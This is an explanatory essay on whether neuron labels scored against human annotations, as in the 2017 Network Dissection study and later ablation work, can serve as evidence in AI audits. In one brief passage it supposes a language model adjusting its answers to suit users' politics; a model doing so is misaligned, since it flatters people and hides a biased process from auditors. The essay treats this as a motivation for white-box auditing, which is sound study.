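# Neuron labels checked against human annotations as evidence in AI audits

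## What an auditor would have to show

A neuron label is a short description, such as "dog" or "staircase", that a researcher gives to one part of a neural network because that part responds to inputs showing the thing described. To check the label against human judgement, the researcher has annotators mark where dogs appear in a set of pictures, then measures how much the marked areas overlap with the areas where the part responds. This work began with image classifiers in the 2010s and later spread to language models. Labels interest AI auditors because they seem to show what a model has learned in training, which its outputs may not reveal. How strongly a label supports an auditor's conclusion depends on what that conclusion is.

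### Audits and their evidence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic inquiry in which someone qualified checks an organisation's conduct, records and technology, so that others can trust that its statements are true or that it meets the standards that apply to it. An audit can involve verification, which means confirming one specific claim, and evaluation, which means measuring or describing a system's properties. A third-party audit is done by outsiders with no stake in the result. These outsiders can include audit firms, standards bodies, researchers, civil society groups and the "notified bodies" that EU member states appoint to assess high-risk AI products (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*). Companies also run internal audits, but these are less credible, partly because companies rarely share the results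 outside the company.

Much of what is called auditing falls short of this. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI components working together as a system, sets three conditions: independent auditors, systematic adherence to a standard, and evaluation of the whole system. The work it covers readily met the last condition but fell short on the other two, and more than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. The review concludes that they look more like evaluations. Similarly, a neuron label with a score is a measurement, and it becomes audit evidence when someone ties it to a definite claim and to a standard fixed in advance.

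Brundage and colleagues want auditors to write down beforehand what counts as sufficient evidence, and to register their questions, metrics and criteria for success before they see results. A test should measure what it is meant to measure (construct validity) under conditions like those of real use (ecological validity), and the auditor should confirm that the tested system is the one in service. Brundage and colleagues concede that generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria do not yet exist for the most capable general-purpose systems.

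Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, separate the question of who could have altered a record from the question of what it covers. Suppose a program computes a digital fingerprint of a web page after a download limit has cut the page short. The fingerprint can be authentic, but it is evidence about only the first part of the page. They therefore ask that each important record include a statement of whether the observation ran to completion, which population it came from, and what the observer left out and why. Without that statement, a record supports no conclusion beyond the observation itself. For neuron labels, coverage is the harder question, because every recorded number may be genuine while the annotations cover a small fraction of the concepts an auditor cares about.

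### Why look inside the model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains why black-box testing, in which an auditor feeds a model inputs and reads its outputs, may not be enough. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and their choice of inputs biases the result. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers on them without fixing the underlying fault. A system can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while reaching its decisions through a biased process. White-box access, meaning permission to inspect a model's weights and internal activity as well as its outputs, would let an auditor look for that process. Casper and colleagues think interpretability tools could help establish whether a model represents a specific concept, though they call the methods imperfect.

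*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "represents" into three levels. At the first level, an internal state represents something if it carries information about it. The second level also requires that the information bear on the system's goals or come in a format the system could use. The third also requires that the system actually use the information. An auditor worried about discrimination usually has the third level in mind. A label checked against annotations is evidence for the first level. It is arguably also evidence for part of the second, because a single number that rises when the concept is present is a very easy format to read.

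### One unit in a doorbell camera

Suppose a doorbell camera's software alerts the owner when it classes a visitor as suspicious. An auditor wants to know whether the software reacts to people with their hoods up.

The software contains a neural network, and a unit is any part of that network that produces a single number, called its activation, for a given input. The units in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) include single neurons, channels of a convolutional network (the usual kind for images), weighted combinations of neurons, and the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a layer's activity into separate parts. Some units produce a number for each location in a picture or each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, but one number per picture is enough for the doorbell.

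The auditor runs 10,000 doorbell pictures through the network and records the activations. These pictures are the probe dataset. Annotators then mark every picture that shows a raised hood, and each mark is a concept annotation. Activations vary by degree whereas the annotations are yes or no, so the auditor picks a firing threshold and says that the unit fires on a picture when its activation lies above that level. With invented figures, one unit might give these counts:

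| | Hood marked | No hood marked | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unit fires | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Unit does not fire | 200 | 9,400 | 9,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The precision of the label "hood" is the share of the unit's firings that are on pictures with hoods, 300 of 400, or 75%. Its recall is the share of pictures with hoods on which the unit fires, 300 of 500, or 60%. The base rate is the share of all pictures in the dataset that have hoods, 500 of 10,000, or 5%. A unit that fired at random would have a precision of about 5%, so 75% is a strong result. Simple agreement would be a poor guide, because the unit and the annotators agree on 97% of pictures, and a unit that never fired would agree with them on 95%.

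Researchers often combine precision and recall into one match score. One such score is intersection over union, which a 2017 study applied to annotated images. Here it divides the 300 pictures where the unit fires and a hood is marked by the 600 where at least one of these holds, which gives 0.5. Researchers must also choose a pass mark, the lowest score at which they will call the unit a hood detector. This choice is separate from the firing threshold, but whether the unit passes depends on both. If the auditor lowers the firing threshold so that the unit fires on 1,500 pictures, 450 of them with hoods marked, recall rises to 90%, precision drops to 30%, and intersection over union falls to 0.29. With a pass mark of 0.4, the unit loses its label even though the network hasn't changed.

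The 100 firings without a marked hood are also hard to interpret. The annotators may have missed some hoods in pictures taken at night, in which case the unit fired correctly. Or all 100 pictures may show umbrellas, which nobody marked, and the unit is polysemantic (it fires for unrelated things). The counts are the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing the annotation coverage, meaning which concepts the annotators marked, on how many examples, and how completely.

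Papers differ on which quantity they call precision and which they call recall. The table treats the unit as a detector of hoods. Oikarinen and colleagues instead measure how well the label predicts the unit's firing, so they would call the 75% "recall" and the 60% "precision". Their toy example has six animal pictures and a unit that fires on three of them. The label "animal" gets a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, and the two values swap if the unit is treated as the detector. A reader comparing papers should check whether the denominator is the number of firings or the number of inputs that carry the concept. Intersection over union is the same under both conventions.

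### Four claims

An auditor might ask the doorbell labels to support any of four claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. *Match:* on the probe dataset, the unit fires where annotators marked hoods.
2. *Deployment:* it also does so on the pictures that cameras take on real doorsteps.
3. *Use:* the model uses the unit when it classes a visitor as suspicious.
4. *Absence:* if no unit matches "hood", the model does not represent hoods.

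The table comes close to establishing the match claim, provided the auditor reports precision and recall together. A label that is too broad, such as "animal", can score well on precision alone, and one that is too narrow can score well on recall alone. The auditor also has to fix the threshold and the pass mark beforehand, and to test the label on different pictures from those that suggested it, which Oikarinen and colleagues recommend as a guard against overfitting. A search over 500 units and 1,000 concepts makes half a million comparisons, so some pairs will overlap by chance. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) warns that interpretability metrics can validate structure no more meaningful than a random baseline. Repeating the search with shuffled annotations would show how high a pair can score by chance.

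For the deployment claim, the auditor needs annotated pictures from actual doorsteps, run through the version of the model that customers have. The label can be much less precise there even if the unit behaves identically, because precision depends on the base rate. Say that in summer only 50 visitors in 10,000 have their hoods up. If the unit still fires on 60% of them (30 visitors) and about 1% of everyone else (roughly 105), precision falls from 75% to 22%. The unit may also behave differently, since rain, darkness or a different lens could shift its activations across the threshold.

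Matching alone cannot establish the use claim. Joshi and colleagues explain why using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question: whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether, in a particular case, a change would have led to a different outcome. Evidence on one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. For instance, the network might detect shadowed faces early on, and that earlier signal might drive both the hood unit and the alert. The unit's firing and the alerts would then rise and fall together even though the unit contributed nothing to the alerts.

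The natural test is ablation, which means switching the unit off and checking whether the alerts change. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) includes this test in its definition, under which part of a model represents a concept if it is active for instances of the concept and if removing or manipulating it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. Harding's (2023) related criteria, restated in *Representation in large language models* (2025), require that the system use the information for its task and that the internal state be capable of getting the concept wrong. That last condition is contested, and *Representation in large language models* leaves it out, but it matters for the umbrellas. Baker and colleagues point out that if representing means only carrying information, a state that responds to faces and to face-like power sockets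 correctly represents "face or socket". Calling the response to sockets an error assumes that the state is for detecting faces, and an auditor who counts umbrellas as false firings likewise assumes that the unit is for detecting hoods.

If ablating the unit changes the alerts, the unit matters under the conditions tested, but not necessarily under others. If the unit also fires for umbrellas, the auditor has to check that the alerts change for hooded visitors. If the alerts don't change, another part of the network may be doing the same job. A visitor who complains and asks whether the camera would have flagged him without the hood is asking a counterfactual question about his own case, which an average over many pictures does not answer. Researchers' own claims can also go beyond their evidence. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half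 could be read as saying more than the method supported. They attributed this to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

The absence claim differs because the auditor has no label and infers absence from a search that found nothing. This kind of inference can be legitimate. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to rule out that a language model adjusts its answers to suit users' politics. They argue that if a classifier could not predict from the model's internal representations whether a user had revealed conservative or liberal views, that would be stronger evidence than a batch of innocuous answers. But their classifier can use the internal representations as a whole, whereas a search for labels tests one unit at a time. Three units might each fire on a different fifth of the hooded pictures and on nothing else. Each would score 0.2 and fail a pass mark of 0.4,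 but together they would detect 60% of the hooded pictures.

An auditor who fails to read a concept out of a network has not shown that the concept is missing. Baker and colleagues note that brain scans can miss a signal that is too local or too brief for the scanner, and that such a failure always tests two hypotheses together, one about whether the information is present and one about its format. In the loosest sense, a network that takes in a picture of a hood almost certainly represents the hood somewhere, since its early layers still hold much of the picture. So an auditor who asserts absence has to say which sense of "represents" is at issue and which methods of reading the network failed. The search should cover combinations of units, several layers and a range of thresholds, and the auditor should show that the same search finds concepts the model demonstrably uses. The annotators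 must also have marked enough hoods, because otherwise no unit could have received the label "hood", whatever the network contains.

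## The 2017 study that matched units to Broden annotations

Before 2017, researchers usually labelled a unit by showing people the pictures that activated it most strongly and asking what those pictures had in common. This took human effort for every unit, and image classifiers were growing quickly. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead used pictures in which annotators had already marked many concepts. Its program runs these pictures through a network and scores every unit against every concept. The classifiers it studied, such as AlexNet and ResNet, are long outdated, but other researchers have since applied the procedure to newer ones.

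### What the annotators had marked

Bau and colleagues named their probe dataset Broden, for "broadly and densely labelled". They built it by merging five existing datasets and adding colour names:

| Category | Average pictures per class | Number of classes | Where the labels came from |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Colour | 59,250 | 11 | Software |
| Material | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| Part | 854 | 234 | Pascal-Part and ADE |
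| Object | 491 | 584 | Pascal-Context and ADE |
| Texture | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Scene | 38 | 468 | ADE |

In Broden, objects, parts and materials are labelled pixel by pixel, while a scene or texture label covers the whole image. A program, not a human annotator, gave each pixel one of eleven common colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

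The longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), gives a total of 1,197 classes. The class counts in the table add up to 1,376, probably because some words belong to more than one category. "Skyscraper", for instance, appears in the results as both an object and a scene.

Choices made in merging the datasets limit which labels a unit can get. Bau and colleagues combined synonyms, ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", excluded 29 very general words such as "machine", and dropped every class with fewer than ten pictures. No unit can therefore be labeled a detector of left legs, even if it fires on nothing else. Zhou and colleagues add that a unit that detects the corner of a room has no matching class in Broden, and that a unit that detects the legs of wooden stools will get a low score for "chair"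 because it misses the rest of every chair.

One or two bad annotations can easily make a class with the minimum of ten pictures gain or lose a detector. An auditor would therefore have much weaker grounds for a label, or for drawing any conclusion from the lack of one, when studying a rare type of scene than when studying a common object.

### From activations to a label

The units in the study are channels of convolutional layers. Such a channel applies the same small filter all over a picture, so it produces a grid of activations, one for each location. The grid is coarser than the picture. For a unit $k$ and a concept $c$, the procedure has six steps:

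1. Run every Broden picture $x$ through the network and record the unit's grid of activations, $A_k(x)$.
2. Pool the unit's activations from all locations in all pictures, and find the firing threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% exceed:
$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$
3. Enlarge the grid to the size of the annotation by filling in the values between neighbouring activations (bilinear interpolation). The enlarged grid is $S_k(x)$.
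4. Turn it into a yes-or-no mask $M_k(x)$, which contains every point where $S_k(x) \geq T_k$.
5. Compare the mask with $L_c(x)$, the area where the concept is marked, and add up the results over the dataset:
$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$
6. Repeat this for all concepts and keep the one with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector of the concept.

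The method does not require retraining the network. It sets a separate threshold for each unit, so units with generally large activations fire no more often than units with small ones.

A tiny invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a unit produces a grid of four activations for a picture of a bedroom: 8 and 4 in the top row, 2 and 0 in the bottom row. To enlarge the grid to three by three, place these four numbers at the corners and fill each gap with the average of its neighbours. (The real procedure centres each activation on the patch of the picture that produced it.) Say that the unit's threshold over the whole dataset is 5, and that an annotator has marked a lamp along the top of the picture:

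| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 8: fires, lamp | 6: fires, lamp | 4: lamp |
| Middle | 5: fires | 3.5 | 2 |
| Bottom | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The unit fires on three squares and the lamp covers three. They share two squares and together cover four, so the IoU for this picture is 2/4, or 0.5.

A second picture shows an office without a lamp, and the unit fires on six squares of bright window. This adds nothing to the intersection and six squares to the union, so the IoU over both pictures is 2/10, or 0.2. This is lower than the average of the two separate scores (0.25) because the formula adds up the areas before dividing, which gives more weight to pictures with a lot of firing.

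The last picture in the example is a close-up of woven cloth from the texture dataset, and the unit fires on all nine squares. This picture is left out of the IoU because Bau and colleagues score each concept only on pictures with at least one annotation in the concept's category, and the cloth has no object annotations. Including it would lower the IoU to 2/19, or about 0.11. The rule is sensible because nobody looked for lamps in the texture pictures, so an unmarked lamp there would wrongly count against the unit.

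The rule has a drawback, however, because a unit's scores for "lamp" and "woven" come from different pictures and the procedure picks the higher one. One unit in the fourth layer of AlexNet shows how this could mislead. Human raters called it a "windows" detector, but the program chose the texture "chequered". Firing on windows in street scenes could not have lowered the score for "chequered", since street scenes have no texture annotations. A unit can therefore get a texture label no matter how much it fires on ordinary photographs, so an auditor who sees the label "chequered" should check what the unit does outside the texture pictures.

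Keeping only the best-matching concept also hides anything else a unit responds to. Bau and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet, another classifier, that fires on both horses and dogs, but its label would name only one of them.

To compare whole layers, Bau and colleagues count unique detectors, meaning the distinct concepts that have at least one detector. A plain count of labelled units would be misleading because several units can share a label. For example, a results page from their laboratory, MIT CSAIL, for an early stage of AlexNet's training (*88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*) lists ten units labelled "grass" and nine labelled "sky".

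### The human check

Bau and colleagues tested whether the labels make sense to people, using paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The test covered the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes.

Bau and colleagues began with phrases from an earlier study, in which three people had described each of the same units after seeing the picture patches that activated it most. New raters judged whether each unit's phrase was valid, and Bau and colleagues set aside the units whose phrase was not. For each remaining unit, raters saw fifteen pictures with the most active regions highlighted and said whether a given word or phrase described most of those regions. Phrases from people and from the program appeared in random order, and the raters did not know which were which.

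| Layer | Units with a valid human phrase | Human phrases accepted | Program's labels accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The program does best at conv5, the last of these layers, where objects and parts are common. It does worst at conv1, where units respond to simple patterns. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result there to Broden's vocabulary, whose colours and textures describe only a minority of the units well. Raters accepted 82% of the human phrases for the same units. Much of the failure at conv1 therefore comes from gaps in the annotations, and a larger vocabulary might fix it without any change to the network or the formula.

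Zhou and colleagues split the results further by type of concept. At conv5, raters accepted 86% of the program's labels on scene units, 75% on object units and only 39% on texture units. For the texture units they accepted 96% of the human phrases, so the units were not especially hard to describe. An auditor therefore has more reason to trust an object label such as "bed" than a texture label such as "swirly", even if the two have the same IoU.

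The 71% figure is encouraging but narrow. It excludes the 62 units at conv5 that had no valid human phrase. If the program's labels for all of those were bad, about 54% of all 256 units would have good labels. The raters also saw only the regions where each unit was most active, so they could accept "lamp" for a unit that fires on windows at slightly lower activations, or for one that misses most lamps. The published table does not separate results by IoU, so an auditor can't use it to learn how much more often people accept a label with a score of 0.15 than one with a score of 0.05.

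### The rotation test

A sceptic could object that individual units are not special. A layer with 256 units produces 256 numbers for each location in a picture, and these can be treated as a point in a 256-dimensional space. Each unit is one axis of that space, but there are infinitely many other directions, each a weighted combination of units. Earlier researchers had reported that random combinations were just as easy to interpret as single units. If this were right, a label on unit 16 would be weak evidence of how the network organises its information, because a random combination would have received a label too.

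Bau and colleagues tested the objection by rotating the space. To see what this does, take two units, with $a$ responding to lamps and $b$ responding to grass, and replace them with two mixtures:

$$p = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad q = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$p$ now rises for both lamps and grass, so it is a poor detector of either. But no information is lost, because $a = (p-q)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (p+q)/\sqrt{2}$.

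They did the same with all 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on scenes, using a random rotation $Q$. If $f(x)$ is the layer's output and $g$ is the rest of the network, the rotated layer outputs $Qf(x)$. The rest of the network can reverse the rotation first, so that $g(Q^{T}Qf(x)) = g(f(x))$ and every picture gets the same classification as before.

The number of unique detectors nevertheless fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and the other on objects, and the number fell in both. They also checked that a network can learn from a rotated layer. After they retrained the upper layers from scratch, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

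In these layers, concepts line up with individual units far more often than with random directions, which rules out the sceptic's claim for them. The rotated units went through the same search over 1,197 concepts, with the same firing rate and pass mark, and far fewer concepts had a detector. Chance matches and a generous pass mark therefore cannot explain most of the original result. They might explain some of it, since about a fifth as many distinct concepts still had detectors after the rotation, and the test does not show which of the original labels arose this way.

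For an auditor, the most important lesson may be that a missing label doesn't show that the network lacks the information. The rotated layer holds the same information as the original but loses most of its labels, so the number of labels depends on how a network arranges its information as well as on what that information is.

Later work found that single units are not special in every network. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the rotation on three newer classifiers. In a standard ResNet-50, the share of units with a label fell, as in 2017. They then trained a version without the ReLU (a function that sets each unit's negative activations to zero) at the output of each block of layers. In this version the share stayed the same under rotation, and in ConvNeXt, which also has no such function at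 that point, it rose.

Their explanation is that a ReLU treats each unit separately. Later layers generally can't undo a rotation applied before a ReLU, but they can undo swapping units or rescaling them by positive amounts. The ReLU therefore makes the units special directions, and nothing built into a layer without one favours them. The two networks without ReLUs also had far fewer labelled units to begin with, so there were fewer that rotation could remove. Still, an auditor can't assume that the 2017 result holds for a different architecture, and would have to rotate the layer in question and count its labelled units again.

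### How good the matches are

Timo Freiesleben, in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds the results much less impressive than Bau and colleagues make them sound. He points out that even the best examples they display reach an IoU of only about 30%. He considers the IoU threshold of 0.04 surprisingly low and finds no justification for it. In ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors, only a small fraction of units meet the threshold, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. A single concept can also have many detectors, up to 37 for "airplane". He also objects that overlap does not show whether the classifier uses a unit, and that ablation is needed to test this.

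The 30% figure holds up. MIT CSAIL (2017) showed eight units from another classifier, DenseNet, in slides for a conference talk. One has an IoU of 0.327 and the other seven range from 0.125 to 0.167. These are showcase examples, and typical labelled units score lower. MIT CSAIL's *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists every conv5 unit from one stage in training an AlexNet to classify scenes. The best, a car detector, scores 0.19. Of the 102 units that meet the 0.04 threshold, only 16 reach 0.10, and 37 have scores that round to 0.04 or 0.05.

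If a unit's firing area is as large as the marked area, an IoU of 0.30 corresponds to a precision and recall of 46% each, and an IoU of 0.04 to about 8% each. An IoU of 0.30 therefore doesn't mean that the unit is right 30% of the time. A low score can also have innocent causes. The threshold is deliberately strict, so a unit may fire on a horse's head and leave the rest of the horse uncovered. Zhou and colleagues add that enlarging a coarse grid can shift the mask by a few pixels, and that a unit for something more specific than any Broden class will overlap badly with the nearest class.

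A low score is therefore weak evidence against a unit, but it doesn't justify relying on the unit's label either. A unit that detects horses' heads precisely and a unit that fires on all sorts of brown things could both score 0.05. Freiesleben is still right that someone has to show that 0.04 separates good labels from bad ones. The human check doesn't show this, because its results are not broken down by score.

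His point about the unmatched concepts is less damaging. It is evidence against the view he is criticising, that networks store all human concepts in single units. It is little evidence about whether ResNet carries information about the other three quarters, because a rotation can remove most of the labels and leave the information intact. Some concepts may also have gone unmatched because they had too few pictures, and others because they were no use in the classifier's task. Bau and colleagues found, for example, that almost no colour detectors emerged in a network trained on colourless pictures.

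### Why a stable ranking is not enough

Bau and colleagues partly addressed the pass mark in the original paper, years before Freiesleben wrote. They say that changing the pass mark changes the number of detectors in every network but not the ranking of the networks. ResNet has the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and networks trained on scenes have more than networks trained on objects. The stable ranking is a reasonable defence of the study's main conclusions, because the study's purpose was to compare architectures and training methods.

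The ranking does depend on other choices. Zhou and colleagues report that VGG comes first when the number of unique detectors is divided by the number of units in the layer, and they acknowledge that the raw count may favour large networks. But even a stable ranking would not establish whether the label on any given unit is correct.

The stable ranking of the networks is no evidence that few labels are accidental. If half the labels in every network were accidental, removing them would halve every total and leave the ranking unchanged. Similarly, if examiners raise the pass mark from 40 to 60, the school with the most passes may well stay at the top, but this doesn't show whether a particular pupil who scored 45 knows chemistry.

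In the AlexNet trained to classify scenes, unit 110 has the label "person", with an IoU of 0.05. Unit 73 also matches "person" best, but it gets no label because its IoU is just under the pass mark of 0.04. With a pass mark of 0.10, unit 110 would lose its label too, and the network would have 14 unique detectors instead of 64. MIT CSAIL's *48/256 units covering 21 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* covers an AlexNet trained to predict sounds from video frames. The scene classifier would still rank above the sound network if fewer than 14 of the sound network's 21 concepts had a detector at the higher pass mark. But an auditor who had reported that the scene classifier has a unit for people would have to withdraw the claim.

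Totals can also stay almost constant while individual labels change, so an auditor who checked only the totals would miss these changes. MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* describes the same scene classifier later in its training. The classifier has three fewer labelled units and three fewer concepts than before. Unit 123 has changed from a "mountain" detector with a score of 0.05 to a "tree" detector with a score of 0.04. Other labels are much steadier. Unit 74 is a car detector with a score of 0.19 both times.

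Using one pass mark for all concepts is also a problem because some concepts are much easier to match than others. MIT CSAIL's *166/384 units covering 20 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* describes the fourth layer of an AlexNet very early in training. About 43% of the units already pass, and many of them are "grass" detectors with scores of up to 0.14. Grass tends to fill large areas with a uniform colour and texture, so a unit probably needs very little training to overlap with it. The wheel detector in the more fully trained scene classifier scores slightly lower, at 0.13, but a wheel is small and has a definite shape, so that match is likely to be much harder to get by accident.

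To judge a single label, an auditor would therefore want to compare its score with the scores the same concept gets from units with no particular connection to it. These could be randomly rotated units or the units of an untrained network, which Bau and colleagues included in their tests. If rotated units often reach 0.05 for "person", unit 110's score is unremarkable, but if they almost never do, the label deserves a closer look even though its IoU is low.

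## Removing labelled units to see whether the model uses them

A high IoU shows only that a unit's firing correlates with a concept, and it does not depend on what later layers do with the unit's activations. If an engineer cut every connection leading out of a hood unit, the unit could no longer affect any alert, but its IoU would stay the same.

A feature of a language model can match a pattern in the input but have little effect on the output, or vice versa. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an input score, for how well it captures patterns in the text the model reads, and an output score, for how much it influences the text the model writes. A feature associated with the word "primary" has an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005, while one associated with "hair" scores 0 on input and 0.808 on output. Amplifying features that score well only on input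 has little effect on what the model writes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, therefore recommend removing or changing the information in question to see what happens downstream.

### One unit at a time

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed individual units from AlexNet and ResNet-18 classifiers, some trained on 365 kinds of scene and others on 1,000 kinds of object. They set only one unit's weights and bias to zero, so that it contributed nothing for any picture, and then measured the network's accuracy on pictures held back from training.

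In the AlexNet trained on scenes, removing a unit in the last convolutional layer that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%. But accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points, and accuracy on fountains and hot springs also fell.

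The drop in overall accuracy is almost bound to be small, because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes and complete failure on one class could lower it by no more than about 0.27 points. An earlier paper, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), had found that highly selective units matter little to overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this, but they argue that an average over all classes is the wrong measure of a specialised unit's effect.

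For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Chance tends to inflate the largest of 365 losses, especially with only 200 test pictures per class. As a control, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, using the kind of rotation that the 2017 study had used. This lowered accuracy on the worst-hit classes by less than removing actual units did, so luck cannot explain the whole effect.

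Removing units with a higher IoU tended to cause larger losses in the worst-hit class, but a unit's selectivity for one class was more strongly linked to these losses. Zhou and colleagues think that units aligned with a concept spread their contribution over many classes, which is plausible because a concept such as a bed appears in several kinds of room. They also trained a simple model to predict, from a unit's IoU with every concept, which class would suffer most without it. On networks not used in training, the model was right 38.67% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for uniform guessing. The annotations therefore carry information about how a network uses its units, although the model's predictions were wrong for most units.

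### Groups of units in a scene classifier

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of units from VGG-16, another scene classifier, whose last convolutional layer has 512 units. For each class, they first removed every unit separately and ranked the units by the damage on training pictures. They then removed the top units together and measured accuracy on other pictures. For ski resorts they report:

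| Units removed | Ski resort against all other scenes (chance is 50%) | All 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The two columns use different tests, so their losses are not directly comparable. Removing four units eliminates more than half of the network's margin over chance on ski resorts, and removing twenty eliminates nearly all of it. Across classes, removing the twenty most important units for a class lowers accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average.

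The four most important units for ski resorts are labelled snow, mountain, house and tree, which is a sensible list. The labels come from a segmentation model trained on human annotations, so they reflect those annotations only indirectly. Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much damage removing them caused, and looked up the labels afterwards. The experiment could therefore have come out the same if the layer had ten snow units and nine of them did nothing for ski resorts. An auditor, however, usually starts with a label and wants to know whether the unit with that label matters.

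Bau and colleagues did choose units by their label in a second experiment, on a network that generates pictures of churches. They switched off the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree", and the area covered by trees fell by 53.3% over 10,000 generated pictures. The buildings stayed, and the network filled in walls and windows that the trees would have hidden. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky. This is the best evidence in either paper that a label chosen in advance predicts what a group of units does, though nearly half of the tree area remained.

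A classifier is harder to test in this way because it may have no output for the labelled concept. VGG-16 has a unit that detects airplanes, but the model's outputs are scenes such as "runway" and "hangar". The tester therefore has to say beforehand which outputs should change after removing the unit if the label is right.

### Do small losses count against a label?

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* sets two criteria for a part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present (*coactivation*), and it must play the concept's role in producing the prediction (*functional role*). Ablation tests the second criterion. The criteria correspond to what we expect of a person who has learned a concept. Someone who has learned addition can recognise it and solve new sums. By analogy, a part of a network represents addition if it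 is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer add without it.

Freiesleben argues that labelled units do badly on the second criterion. He notes that removing a unit has little effect on overall accuracy and a fairly small effect on individual classes, around 8% on average and 50% in one extreme case. He infers that a ResNet would probably detect airplanes almost as well with all 37 of its "airplane" units removed, and counts this against the claim that the units represent the concept.

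The overall losses are weak evidence for this, for the arithmetical reason given above. The 8% figure doesn't appear in the text of Zhou and colleagues' paper, and it looks low for the last convolutional layer of their AlexNet, where more than half of the units each lower accuracy on some class by over 10 points when removed. The claim about the 37 airplane units is a conjecture, and the group experiments give some reason to doubt it. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five most important units for a class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points, and when they removed ten, it fell by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. However, they chose the important units by how much removing them lowered accuracy, so nobody has shown that removing 37 units with the same label would be as harmful.

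A more general reply to Freiesleben is that several units may carry the same concept. Suppose the doorbell software has two hood units. Each outputs 4 when a hood is up and 0 otherwise, and the software sends an alert when their sum exceeds 3. If the auditor removes only one unit, the other still outputs 4 when a hood is up, so the alerts don't change. If she removes both, the alerts stop. Testing the units separately would give each an importance of zero, even though together they determine every alert.

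*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) provides evidence that concepts are often spread over many units. Using the Broden annotations, Fong and Vedaldi trained weighted combinations of AlexNet's units to recognise each concept and compared them with the best single unit. The combinations did better on average, and up to four times better for some colours. In tests of whether a picture contained a concept, performance levelled off at about 50 units for most categories and about 15 for scenes. Many units also helped with several concepts. However, Fong and Vedaldi trained these combinations themselves, so the results show that the information is spread out but not that AlexNet combines it in the same way.

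I think the redundancy reply succeeds, but anyone who makes it concedes a lot to Freiesleben. If fifteen units share a concept, he is right to attack the view that a single unit stores it. But if removing one unit does little, that doesn't show that the model does not use the concept. An auditor who cares about discrimination needs to know whether the model uses the concept, even if it is spread across many units.

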